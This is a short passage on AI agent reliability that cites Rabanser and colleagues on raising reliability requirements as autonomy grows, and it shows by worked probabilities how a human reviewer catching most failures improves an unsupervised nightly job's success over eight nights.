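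Even if supervision had no effect on the agent's behaviour, it would still affect how much harm an unpredictable failure does. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should therefore rise with autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. In the nightly job example, the unsupervised agent has a 43% chance of succeeding eight nights in a row. If a reviewer caught and corrected nine in ten of its failures, the chance would be 92%.
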